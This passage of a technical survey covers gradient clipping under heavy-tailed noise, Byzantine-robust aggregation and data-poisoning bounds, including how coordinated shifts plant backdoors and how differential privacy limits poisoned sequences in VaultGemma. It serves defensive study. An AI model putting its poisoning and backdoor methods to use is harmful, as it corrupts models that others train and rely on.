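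No other treatment of outliers can improve the exponent in general. Zhang and colleagues proved that any algorithm that learns about F only through noisy gradients needs at least this many of them for some smooth loss and some noise satisfying the assumption. This is a worst-case result, and problems with more structure can be easier. *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (Fradin, Sadiev and colleagues, 2025) adds the assumption that individual examples' gradients, and not just their mean, change smoothly with the parameters. A method can then compare the same example's gradient at two successive parameter settings, which cancels much of its noise. A method that does not know p may need more gradients, and the best rate the paper reports for that case has the exponent 2p/(p − 1).

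| p | General case | Individual gradients also smooth (in mean square) | p unknown to the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

### Average runs and single runs

Theorem 3.1 concerns the average over many runs, but a team may train a large model only once. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. If the permitted probability of failure δ is 0.001, the resulting bound for a single run is 1,000 times the bound on the average. Theorists therefore look for high-probability guarantees, in which the bound grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/δ.

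Clipping makes this possible because a sum of bounded terms rarely strays far from its mean. A plain average of heavy-tailed draws has no such protection. Nobile and Grohs lower their thresholds slightly, by an amount that depends on δ, and obtain an error term of

49σ²·((log(1/δ) + log T + ¼)/n)^(2(p−1)/p).

For δ = 0.001, T = 10,000 and p = 1.5, this is about 40 times the corresponding term in the bound on the average, much less than 1,000 times. The log T appears because the estimate must be accurate at all T steps simultaneously.

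Unclipped descent can also have high-probability guarantees if the tails are lighter. Tong and colleagues study noise whose moments are all finite, such as lognormal noise, and bound the training gradients of ordinary SGD. Their bound includes a factor of exp(2·(log(T/δ))^(1/β)), where a larger β means lighter tails. This factor grows more slowly than any power of T, but it is still about 3,000 when β = 2, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01. They also assume a cap on the learning rate times the length of the true gradient, which their version with clipping does not need.

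### From clipping to normalisation

Zhang and colleagues, who clipped the batch gradient, were the first to prove convergence for smooth losses under the finite-moment assumption. They wanted to explain why Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, trains language models better than plain SGD. Heavy-tailed noise is at best part of the reason, though this does not affect the theorem. According to *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023), Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam keeps its advantage when every step uses the full data set, which removes sampling noise.

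Later work sought guarantees for single runs. Cutkosky and Mehta (2021) obtained one with a method that clips each gradient, adds it to a running average of past gradients (momentum) and takes a step of fixed length in the direction of that average. Their rate matches that of Zhang and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. Sadiev and colleagues (2023) showed that for smooth convex losses, the excess loss after T steps falls as T^(−(p−1)/p), again up to logarithmic factors. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed that clipping is enough without momentum or fixed-length steps, and removed a factor of log T. But as Nobile and Grohs note, the user has to set the threshold and the learning rate from δ and the initial gap Δ, which is usually unknown.

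Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024), in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, object to this whole line of theory. The proofs call for large, increasing thresholds, whereas practitioners use small constant ones. The thresholds depend on properties of the problem that the user does not know. Even with that knowledge, the bounds are worse than necessary in nearly all the quantities involved. Hübler and colleagues study normalised descent instead, which divides the batch gradient G by its own length:

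θ_new = θ − η·G/‖G‖.

Normalised descent takes steps of fixed length η along −G/‖G‖, so there is no threshold to choose. It can handle heavy tails because the component of the true gradient along G/‖G‖ is at least ‖∇F‖ − 2‖G − ∇F‖. The error ‖G − ∇F‖ appears in this bound only to the first power, and its average is finite for any p above 1. The usual analysis of SGD squares the error, so its bound becomes infinite when the variance is infinite. Normalised descent still needs an accurate direction, so a large batch or momentum has to average out the noise first.

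Hübler and colleagues proved convergence with high probability, and Liu and Zhou (2025) reached the optimal rate without clipping, using normalisation, batches and momentum. *Revisiting Gradient Normalization and Clipping for Nonconvex SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) also argues that normalisation is sufficient by itself, and that combining the two improves on clipping alone. However, *Why is Normalization Preferred?* (2026) objects that the proof of sufficiency assumes every individual gradient changes smoothly, in a form that implicitly bounds the noise and so rules out heavy tails.

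Clipping is still useful. Fradin and colleagues use normalised descent for guarantees that hold on average, but clip twice in the version that has a high-probability guarantee. Nobile and Grohs's theorem bounds the average *squared* gradient norm, which is a stricter measure than the average norm because large gradients count for more. They report that normalised descent cannot have a similar bound, but their own method must be given σ and p.

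### When clipping reverses the step

All the clipping theorems above control bias by raising the threshold. With a low threshold, bias can do more than slow training down. Suppose that a per-example gradient is −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1. The true gradient is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = +0.1,

so the parameter should decrease. After clipping at 1, the mean is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8,

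and the parameter increases instead. The step has the wrong direction and is eight times too long. The threshold would have to be above 9 for the sign to be right, which leaves the large gradient almost intact.

A larger batch does not help if each example is clipped separately, because the average step only gets closer to −0.8. If the batch mean is clipped instead, the average step is correct, because the mean of 1,000 gradients is almost always between −1 and 1 and clipping at the same threshold leaves it unchanged. Normalised descent on single examples has the same fault as per-example clipping, since −1 and +10 become −1 and +1, but with batches of 1,000 about 84% of its steps go the right way. If the +10s are genuine, per-example clipping misrepresents the data most in this example, even though it isolates outliers best.

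Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large this error must be when the noise has finite variance σ². They proved that clipped SGD can in general only reach a gradient norm of order

min(σ, σ²/C),

and that no choice of learning rate or number of steps removes this floor. To prove that it is unavoidable, they constructed a loss in which a few examples pull the parameter to one place and the rest pull it to another. In one version with σ = 1, about 6.7% of the examples have their individual minimum at −4 and the others at 0. The average loss is lowest at −0.27. With clipping at 1, training comes to rest at −0.07.

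That point of convergence is Huber's estimate with a cut-off of 1. Clipping has removed nearly three quarters of the shift that the examples at −4 would otherwise cause, which is harmful if those examples are correct and helpful if someone planted them. In the theorem, this difference counts as error in either case because the target is the mean over all the data.

Koloskova and colleagues compared learning rates in two experiments, one on a quadratic loss with skewed noise and one on logistic regression with a real data set. Without clipping, smaller learning rates led to a smaller final gradient norm, but with clipping, the norm stopped falling at a level that smaller learning rates did not lower.

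The floor disappears in some cases. When every step uses the full data set, clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so it can slow convergence but not prevent it. Symmetric noise is also harmless, as it was for the adaptive filters. If the noise never exceeds a known limit, a threshold above that limit leaves all gradients near the solution unchanged. Koloskova and colleagues warn that a single outlier in the data can make this limit very large. In their bound for per-example clipping with added privacy noise, averaging reduces the sampling noise but not the bias term, as in the 1,000-gradient batch.

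### Fixed thresholds under heavy tails

Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, extend this analysis to noise with infinite variance, for smooth convex losses. Let R be the initial distance from the minimum. With a fixed threshold C that is large enough, the excess loss falls to a floor of order

R·σᵖ/C^(p−1).

Halving the floor requires raising the clipping threshold by a factor of 2 at p = 2, 4 at p = 1.5 and 32 at p = 1.2. There is also a proven matching lower bound, up to constants that depend on p and a cap for very easy problems. It covers every learning-rate schedule fixed in advance.

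The lower bound relies on the same mechanism as the reversed step. Nekrasova and colleagues use a Huber-like loss whose slope is smaller than the clipping bias. The mean clipped gradient then has the same sign everywhere and moves the parameter away from the minimum. The expected error of the latest parameters grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates, so longer training increases it.

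The remedy is to set the threshold according to the planned length of training. If C is constant within a run and proportional to T^(1/p), the excess loss falls at the optimal rate T^(−(p−1)/p), up to logarithmic factors. At p = 1.5, a run of a million steps needs a threshold about 22 times as high as a run of 10,000. Nekrasova and colleagues tested this on the loss ½θ² with skewed Pareto noise, using 1,024 runs per setting and up to a million gradients. When they used the same threshold for every run length (0.1, 0.5, 1 or 4), the error reached a plateau, which was lower for higher thresholds. When they chose a threshold for each run length, the error was still falling at the end.

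Their analysis is closer to real training in two ways. First, they bound only how often large noise occurs and do not require a finite p-th moment. A Pareto distribution with tail index p just misses the moment condition because its p-th moment is infinite, but for p below 2 they obtain the same rate for it. Second, they let the noise grow with the length of the true gradient, as it might early in training, which is less restrictive than assuming a single noise level for all parameters. But when noise is proportional to the gradient, in some cases SGD with a fixed threshold has at least a two-thirds probability of never approaching the minimum, even though the noise vanishes there.

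### What the per-example experiments test

Nobile and Grohs compared per-example clipping with batch clipping and normalised descent on a ten-dimensional quadratic loss. The noise was again Pareto, and each method ran for 2,000 steps with batches of 64 and untuned settings. For p = 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, the average gradient norm was 0.42, 0.57 and 1.07 with batch clipping, and nearly the same with normalised descent. With per-example clipping it was 0.23, 0.27 and 0.33, so it rose much less as the tails got heavier.

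The comparison favours per-example clipping in two ways. First, with the untuned settings, batch clipping and normalised descent could move by at most 0.01 per step, whereas the per-example thresholds rose from 1 to 64 and allowed much longer steps. Much of the gap in the averages may therefore arise because per-example clipping approached the minimum faster. The smallest gradient norms reached were close at p = 1.5 (0.0937 and 0.0940) and differed clearly only at p = 1.2 (0.16 and 0.25). However, per-example clipping kept its lead after Nobile and Grohs tuned all three methods. Second, the noise was symmetric, so clipping bias vanishes at the minimum and the experiment does not test the method's main weakness. Skewed noise like that of Nekrasova and colleagues would be a harder test.

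Per-example clipping raised AlexNet's test accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs by about six percentage points over batch clipping. The version that achieved this used a constant threshold of 45 instead of the threshold from the theorem, and it clipped about 11 of the 64 gradients in a typical batch once training had settled. Nobile and Grohs also tried rising thresholds for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). The best of these reached a validation accuracy of 59.4%, compared with 60.2% for the constant threshold and 57.8% for batch clipping. Among the three rising schedules they report, slower rises gave better results. The differences between these single reported figures are small, but they agree with the common practice of using a constant threshold.

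The GPT-2 experiment with group clipping matches the theorem's assumptions less closely. It used AdamW with a constant clipping threshold, whereas the theorem assumes SGD with a rising one. The final loss improved by less than 0.01, which is consistent with the theory but provides little evidence for it.

### Unbiased or hard to push

The theorems require thresholds that rise with the batch size or the length of training, because the clipping bias must eventually vanish. Higher thresholds also give adversarial examples more influence on the update. Under the rule σ·k^(1/p) with p = 2, where k is the example's position in the batch, the threshold for the 64th example is eight times the threshold for the first. Shuffling prevents an attacker from choosing the position, but in a batch of 64 a planted gradient can still contribute up to about 5.4σ on average.

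Raising the clipping threshold with the batch size reduces the bias on clean data but lets corrupted examples move the average further. Suppose that p = 2, that 1% of each batch is corrupted and that each example's gradient is clipped at σ·√n, where n is the batch size. For a batch of 100, the threshold is 10σ, the clipping bias on clean data is at most 0.1σ, and the corrupted examples together can move the average by up to 0.1σ. For a batch of 10,000, the threshold is 100σ, the bias is at most 0.01σ, and the corrupted examples can move the average by up to σ. If the threshold were held at 10σ, both bounds would stay at 0.1σ for any batch size.

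## Guarantees when a fraction of the examples is corrupted

Random errors partly cancel. If 100 gradients of length 1 point in independent random directions, their sum has a length of about 10, but if they all point in the same direction, it has a length of 100. An adversary can make corrupted gradients point in the same direction without making any of them longer than an ordinary gradient.

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) let the adversary inspect the whole clean data set and replace a fraction ε of it with arbitrary examples. This is a harsher assumption than Huber's mixture model, in which bad examples are mixed in with the good ones and do not depend on them. They also found that planted examples often had a lower loss than genuine ones because the model had already fitted them, just as the fitted line was pulled onto the reading at x = 100. In such cases, a loss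 that gives less weight to badly fitted examples reduces the influence of genuine examples instead of planted ones.

### How far a clipped minority can move the optimum

With per-example clipping, training settles at parameters θ where the clean examples balance the push of the corrupted ones. Let F be the average loss over the clean examples and θ* its minimum. The balance requires (1 − ε)·‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ εC. If F has curvature of at least μ, so that its gradient grows by at least μ per unit of distance from θ*, then

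‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ εC/((1 − ε)μ).

For ε = 0.01, C = 1 and μ = 0.1, the optimum moves by at most about 0.10. The shift comes closest to this limit when the corrupted examples all push in the direction in which F is flattest.

This argument uses the true gradient ∇F for the clean examples, so it is valid only if none of their gradients reaches the clipping threshold at θ. Those that do reach it counteract the corrupted examples less than the curvature suggests. In the AlexNet experiment of Nobile and Grohs, clipping routinely shortened ordinary gradients, which violates this assumption.

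Neural networks also violate the convexity assumption. A loss with positive curvature everywhere has only one minimum, but a network has many equally good parameter settings, because swapping two neurons and their connections changes the parameters without changing the function the network computes. The loss is also nearly flat in many directions in parameter space, and the bound becomes useless as μ approaches zero.

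A bound on the loss, unlike one on the parameters, can hold without curvature. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) prove such a bound for convex losses and plain SGD in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*. If the parameters stay within a distance D of the origin, the excess loss after T steps is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T, plus 2D times the average change the adversary makes to the gradient per step. If every gradient has norm at most C, replacing an example changes its gradient by at most 2C. With one example per step, a corruption fraction ε therefore adds at most 4DεC to the loss, or 0.04 for ε = 0.01 and C = D = 1. They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

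### Replacing the average

Most alternatives to the plain average come from distributed training, in which a server sends the current parameters to many machines, called workers, and combines the gradients they return. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may return anything, whether because it is malicious or faulty. These alternatives can also combine the gradients of single examples, with each example treated as a worker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines several of them.

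The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the gradients' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but discards the εn largest and εn smallest values and averages the rest. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. As with an ordinary median, the strength of each gradient's influence on it does not depend on distance. Median of means splits the gradients into random groups, averages each group and takes a median of those averages. It works as long as fewer than half the groups contain a bad gradient.

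Krum returns one of the gradients unchanged. If up to m of the n gradients may be bad, it adds up each gradient's squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the gradient with the smallest sum. Centred clipping starts from a guess v and updates it by

v_new = v + average of (gᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

With v = 0, one such step is per-example clipping with threshold τ. A good guess v is closer to the ordinary gradients than zero is, so τ can be smaller.

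Several of these rules distort the result even when the data is clean. If about half the gradients are −1 and the rest are +1, the mean is close to 0, but with an odd number of gradients the median and Krum always return −1 or +1. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this problem without any bad workers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by making each class half as common as the one before. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited to this accuracy.

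### A million parameters

Suppose a model has d = 1,000,000 parameters and its clean gradients have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. A typical clean gradient then lies about √d = 1,000 from the true mean, although the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 1. An adversary can place corrupted gradients at the same distance, all in the same direction. Their distance from the mean doesn't distinguish them from clean gradients, but if they make up 1% of the total, they shift the plain average by 10.

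The table gives the approximate error that 1% of the examples can cause under each rule when there are enough examples to make chance errors negligible.

| Rule | Error in the estimated gradient |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | No limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13 |
| Trimmed mean, 1% off each end | 27 |
| Geometric median | 10 |
| Geometric median of the means of groups of 10 | 35 |
| Krum | 1,000 |
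| Centred clipping from a good guess, τ = 1,000 | 10 |
| Spectral filtering (described below) | Of order 0.1 |

The coordinate-wise median shifts by only 0.013 in each parameter, but shifts of that size across a million parameters combine to a Euclidean error of 0.013 × √1,000,000 = 13. Krum has an error of 1,000 even without an adversary, because it selects a single gradient instead of averaging. Averaging the gradients in groups of ten first increases the error, because 1% of bad gradients can corrupt 10% of the groups, while the spread of the clean gradients falls only by a factor of √10.

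All these errors grow in proportion to √d, except those in the first and last rows. If the true gradient has a length of 5, an error of 10 can reverse the step.

### Filtering by direction

Corrupted gradients that shift the average in one direction also increase the variance in that direction. To shift the average by Δ, a fraction ε of the gradients must be about Δ/ε away from the clean average in that direction, which adds roughly ε·(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance. If ε = 0.01 and the clean variance is 1, a shift of 10 adds about 10,000 to the variance, while a shift of 0.1 adds only about 1 and is hard to detect. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the largest shift that can go undetected is therefore of order σ√ε, regardless of the number of parameters.

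SEVER, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, applies this idea to a whole training set. It trains a model in the usual way, computes every example's gradient at the resulting parameters and subtracts the mean gradient. It then finds the direction in which the centred gradients vary most, scores each example by its squared component in that direction, removes some of the highest-scoring examples and trains again. It repeats these steps until the variance no longer looks excessive.

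If the clean gradients meet the variance condition at all parameter settings, then with probability at least 9/10, SEVER finds a point where the true gradient's length is of order σ√ε, plus any error the training method leaves. This holds even if the loss is not convex. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that naive outlier removal works only when the corrupted fraction is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is about 0.1%.

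The guarantee depends on d through the amount of data required. Ensuring that the clean sample behaves well takes on the order of d/ε examples, which is 100 million here before constants and further factors. Storing a gradient for each of a million examples would take 10¹² numbers, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. σ² is the largest variance in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data commonly vary a great deal in a few directions, which makes σ large and corrupted examples harder to detect.

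SEVER was tested on linear models. One was a spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails, each described by 5,116 features. Its error rate was 3% on clean data. With 1% planted examples, the error rate was at most 7.34% with SEVER under any of the attacks tried, and between 13.43% and 20.48% with the other defences. Those defences removed examples according to their loss, gradient length or distance from the mean, or fitted random subsets. In a regression task on drug-discovery data with 10% outliers, the mean squared error was 1.42 with SEVER and 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed good examples.

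At 3% corruption, SEVER's error on the spam data rose to 13.53%. Some planted emails had been classified correctly, so their gradients were zero, and they stood out only after the filter had removed others. Six of 48 attacks relied on this. A third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less for all six, but a defender would have to know that a third round was needed. The experiments also used a simplified filter, which removes a fixed share of examples for a fixed number of rounds and is not covered by the theorem.

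### The error that no method can remove

Suppose that 99% of the clean gradients are 0 and 1% are 10, so that the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. Now suppose that all the clean gradients are 0 and an adversary has replaced 1% of them with 10s. The data are identical in the two cases, but the correct means are 0.1 and 0, so every method is off by at least 0.05 in one of them, however large the data set. Since σ√ε is 0.1 here, SEVER's bound matches this unavoidable error up to a constant factor.

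The error can be smaller when the clean data has thinner tails. If the noise is known to be normal, specialised methods can bring it close to order εσ. But assuming normal noise excludes the rare but correct examples that are hardest to distinguish from planted ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues state the limit in terms of ρ², the typical squared distance between two clean gradients. In the worst case, no rule can have an expected squared error below ερ². The value of ρ² usually grows with the number of parameters, but the worst case occurs when the variation is concentrated, as in the example of the 0s and 10s. When noise is spread evenly over a million directions, ρ² is huge, but spectral filtering can still achieve an error well below ερ².

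### Small shifts that add up

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed experimentally that shifts within normal variation can defeat robust averages. They trained an image classifier with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes. The workers returned updated parameters, and the corrupt 20% all returned the same vector, with each parameter one standard deviation from the mean.

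Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%. Under attack, it fell by 28% with the plain mean, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan (a trimmed mean of vectors chosen by Krum) and 66% with Krum. These drops must be relative, since accuracy cannot fall 66 points from 59.6%.

This order follows from how distances behave across a million parameters. If the variation is independent across parameters, honest and corrupt vectors are both about 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. The corrupt vectors are also identical, so they form a tight cluster, and Krum picks from it. The plain mean reduces the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation per parameter, but it is not a general defence, because a single worker can still ruin it by returning an enormous vector.

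The same approach can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. With 24% of workers corrupt and smaller shifts, the model gave the attacker's label to over 80% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger under each of the three robust rules, compared with 7.3% under the plain mean. But a stronger version of the attack succeeded against the plain mean on every handwritten digit with the trigger.

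Karimireddy and colleagues prove that all rules that use only the current round's gradients share this weakness. A consistent shift does not average out over many rounds as noise does. For a loss with curvature μ, no such rule can guarantee an excess loss below order εσ²/μ, however long training lasts.

The remedy is for each worker to send its momentum, a running average of its own past gradients, and for the server to apply centred clipping around the previous round's result. If the momentum averages over roughly 100 rounds and the parameters change slowly, the noise shrinks to about 7% of its former size. A shift that used to be one standard deviation is then about 14 standard deviations, so it stands out. The guaranteed bound on the average squared gradient norm now falls towards zero in proportion to σ·√((1/n + ε)/T) for n workers and T rounds. The previously unavoidable error from the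 0s and 10s also fades, because honest workers with the same kind of data agree more closely as their noise averages out.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping performed best against almost every attack and often came close to training without attackers. Five workers were corrupt in most tests and 11 in one. The proof for centred clipping covers corruption fractions up to 10%, and its constants are very loose. At ε = 0.01, the bound on squared error is 40ρ², which is worse than returning a clean gradient picked at random. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the numerical bound is.

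The remedy assumes that the same workers stay corrupt. If the corrupt set can change every round, the εσ²/μ limit applies to all algorithms. Ordinary training is closer to this case, because each batch contains different examples and an example that appears once has no history to check. The momentum in a standard optimiser does not help, since it averages gradients after good and bad examples have been mixed. Keeping a history would require grouping the data by a lasting source, such as a website or a contributor, and attackers would then have an incentive to pose as many sources.

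SEVER compares all the examples at one setting of the parameters, so it does not need a history. Its guarantee for a loss with curvature μ is also of order εσ²/μ, where σ² is the largest variance in any one direction.

### From malicious gradients to malicious data

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, results about malicious (Byzantine) workers are not too pessimistic for poisoned data. This holds even though a Byzantine worker can send any vector, while someone who poisons data can only send gradients that some example produces.

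In one form of personalised federated learning, each user trains a model on their own data and a penalty ties these models to a shared one. Assuming convex losses, a constant learning rate, and that every user with enough honest data can recover the model that generated it, a user whose malicious gradients converge can steer the shared model to a given target if and only if some data set would bring it arbitrarily close to that target. This is because any steady malicious gradient corresponds to a false personal model, which the system learns when given a large enough data set consistent with it.

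Impossibility results for malicious users also apply to poisoned data. No algorithm can give a guarantee when half or more of the users are malicious. When a smaller fraction ε is malicious, any algorithm's worst-case error is at least ε/(1 − ε) times the largest disagreement between honest users' preferred models. This factor is about 0.01 for ε = 0.01 and 0.25 for ε = 0.2. The bound for clipped gradients contains the same factor, so a more careful calculation would not remove its dependence on ε.

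The form of the penalty can determine whether an attack succeeds. In an experiment on MNIST, one malicious user faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker gained control of the shared model under a squared-distance penalty, which lets a user's pull grow without limit, but failed under an unsquared distance, which caps each user's pull. For deep networks, Farhadkhani and colleagues' theory covers only training the last layer with all the others fixed, because it requires each user to have a well-defined preferred model.

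### More parameters, more room for attack

Capping each pull protects less and less as a model grows. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, considers linear and logistic regression with H honest and P poisoned examples, trained with per-example clipping or the geometric median. If

d ≥ 169·(H/P)²

and some further conditions hold, then for any target model there is very probably a set of P poisoned examples that makes the target a stationary point of training. With one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. With ten per 100, it is 16,900.

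An honest example's gradient lies along its input. If the inputs have no preferred direction, nearly all of that gradient is perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move. Hoang proves that the average clipped honest gradient has length at most about 12C/√d, where C is the clipping threshold and d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, this is 0.012C. Poisoned examples can all have gradients of length C in the same direction, so an attacker who controls slightly more than 1.2% of the examples can keep the model at any parameters they choose.

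This does not contradict the displacement bound εC/((1 − ε)μ), which requires the clean gradients to be shorter than C. Their typical length grows as √d in this setting, so C must grow with them for the bound to keep applying, and the bound then grows too.

The theorem also requires at least 6,272·d·ln d honest examples, about 150 billion for 1.7 million parameters. Hoang notes that a variant of the proof covers smaller data sets, and the experiments show damage with far fewer examples. In a linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two bad gradients seriously harmed the trimmed mean. Adding parameters steadily reduced this method's error when there was no poison, but with poison the error first fell and then rose. Experiments on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images gave the same U-shaped curve with 60 or 120 bad gradients for 60,000 images. The attacker in these experiments injected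 gradients directly instead of constructing poisoned images, and so had more freedom than a real data set might allow.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with one hidden layer. Their guarantee under poisoning holds only if the layer is neither too narrow nor too wide. In experiments on real data, accuracy rose and then fell as the networks trained on poisoned data got wider.

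Hoang suggests that in high dimensions, no reasonable way of combining gradients may be able to defend against poisoning. SEVER is a counterexample in principle, since Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error of order √ε for linear regression in any number of dimensions. But their theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, which is 10³⁴ for a million parameters and ε = 0.01. No proof therefore establishes what is achievable for large models with realistic amounts of data. Hoang gives only an informal argument for neural networks.

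### When only the labels are wrong

An attacker who can change labels but not inputs is much weaker than one who can change both, because the inputs largely determine the gradients' directions. In softmax classification, changing a label alters an example's gradient by at most an amount proportional to the norm of its input, which limits the damage even without clipping.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the plain mean can be the better choice under label poisoning. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's average gradient and the average over all honest workers. If the workers' data differ so much that poisoned gradients lie within a constant multiple of ξ of the honest average, the squared gradient norm under the plain mean settles at order ε²ξ². No method that treats all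 workers alike can improve on that order. The corresponding bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² for the trimmed mean, which is about 1.6 for ε = 0.1 and 25 for ε = 0.4, and by a factor of 1/ε for centred clipping.

The experiments agree with the theory, although a larger upper bound alone does not prove that a method performs worse. Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten workers, one of which had wrong labels. When each worker held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule, although every rule did worse than training without the attack. A robust average tends to discard honest workers in this setting because each is the only one with its class. When all workers had similar data, the plain mean was clearly the least accurate rule for softmax regression on MNIST.

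Individual examples usually differ from one another far more than workers with large, similar data sets do. This favours the plain mean if the inputs are bounded and only the labels can be wrong. The plain mean offers no protection against an attacker who also chooses the inputs, because one example with an extreme input can move a linear model anywhere.

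## Certificates that limit what poisoned data can do to the trained model

Per-example clipping limits how far one example can move a neural network's parameters in a single step, but not how far it can move the finished model. A certificate is a proven statement about the finished model that holds for every change to the training data within a stated budget, such as any three added examples. The two main ways to get from limited updates to a certificate are adding noise at every step, which makes models trained with and without the bad examples hard to tell apart, and computing a region that contains every parameter setting an adversary could reach.

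### Hiding an example in noise

Differential privacy is a property of training procedures that use randomness. Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a data set, but it also limits poisoning. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models, such as all models that give a particular wrong answer. A procedure is differentially private with parameters ε_DP and δ if

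P(model trained on D′ is in S) ≤ exp(ε_DP) · P(model trained on D is in S) + δ

for every such pair of data sets and every S. Apart from the small term δ, an attacker who controls one example can therefore make a bad outcome at most exp(ε_DP) times as likely.

Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to train neural networks this way. At each step, their method draws a random batch and clips each per-example gradient to length C. It then adds normally distributed noise to the sum before dividing by the batch size:

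θ_new = θ − η · (clip(g₁) + … + clip(gₙ) + noise)/n.

The standard deviation of the noise in each parameter is a fixed multiple of the clipping threshold C. Clipping is essential because no fixed amount of noise could mask a gradient of unlimited length. With clipping, adding an example changes the sum of gradients by at most C, whatever the example contains, and noise of a similar size can mask that change.

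Each training step reveals a little about whether an example was in the training data, so the trainer also has to use an accounting method to bound the total privacy loss over all steps. The bound is tighter if the batches are random and secret, because an attacker then doesn't know which steps used the example.

The accounting does not require a convex loss, a fixed target or a stable noise distribution, requirements that caused problems for the older guarantees. The limit C applies at any parameters training reaches. The proof relies only on noise that the trainer adds, whose distribution is known exactly, so the noise in the data can have any distribution.

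### Several poisoned examples

For k poisoned examples, the inequality applies k times in a row. If an outcome has probability p after training on clean data, its probability after poisoning is at most

exp(k·ε_DP)·p + δ·(exp(k·ε_DP) − 1)/(exp(ε_DP) − 1).

Suppose that ε_DP = 2, that δ is negligible and that clean training produces a certain bad behaviour with probability 0.001. One poisoned example can raise this probability to at most 0.0074, two to 0.055 and three to 0.40. For four, the formula gives 2.98, which is useless as a limit because no probability exceeds 1. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome gives a limit of 0.9997, which is hardly better. If the behaviour is rarer, the bound remains useful for only a few more poisoned examples. With a clean probability of one in a million, the limit is 0.16 for six examples, and the formula exceeds 1 at seven.

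*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extends the argument from probabilities to the expected value of a loss the attacker wants to minimize, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If δ = 0, poisoning k examples cannot reduce this expected loss below exp(−k·ε_DP) times its value on clean data. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes at least 24 poisoned examples when ε_DP = 0.1 and at least two when ε_DP = 2. If δ is positive, enough poisoned examples may reduce the expected loss to zero.

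Ma and colleagues also attacked two simpler private learners, one that adds noise to the loss before minimising it and one that adds noise to the finished parameters. The attacker knew the training data and the distribution of the noise, but not the specific noise drawn. With enough poisoned examples the attacks worked, but they did less damage than the theory allows. They suggest that differential privacy may protect better than their bound predicts. However, they used gradient descent to search for effective poisoned examples, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

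### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

Google used private training for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε_DP ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.614C per parameter.

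Batches that large are necessary because the noise affects every parameter. Across a billion parameters, its total length is about 19,400C. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 0.04C, but a batch of 1,000 would leave it at 19C, far longer than any clipped gradient. Sinha and colleagues shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make larger batches practical.

If a model trained on clean data would show the bad behaviour with probability 0.001, the guarantee at ε_DP = 2 limits that probability to about 0.40 with three poisoned sequences, and gives no useful limit for more. The δ term adds less than one in a hundred million. The count is for added sequences, because VaultGemma's accounting compares training on a sequence with training on a blank that contributes no gradient. Swapping a clean sequence for a poisoned one takes two such changes, so the guarantee gives a useful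 limit for only one swap. Keeping the limit at 0.40 for 250 added sequences, matching the number of documents that sufficed to plant a backdoor in one set of experiments, would require an ε_DP of 0.024.

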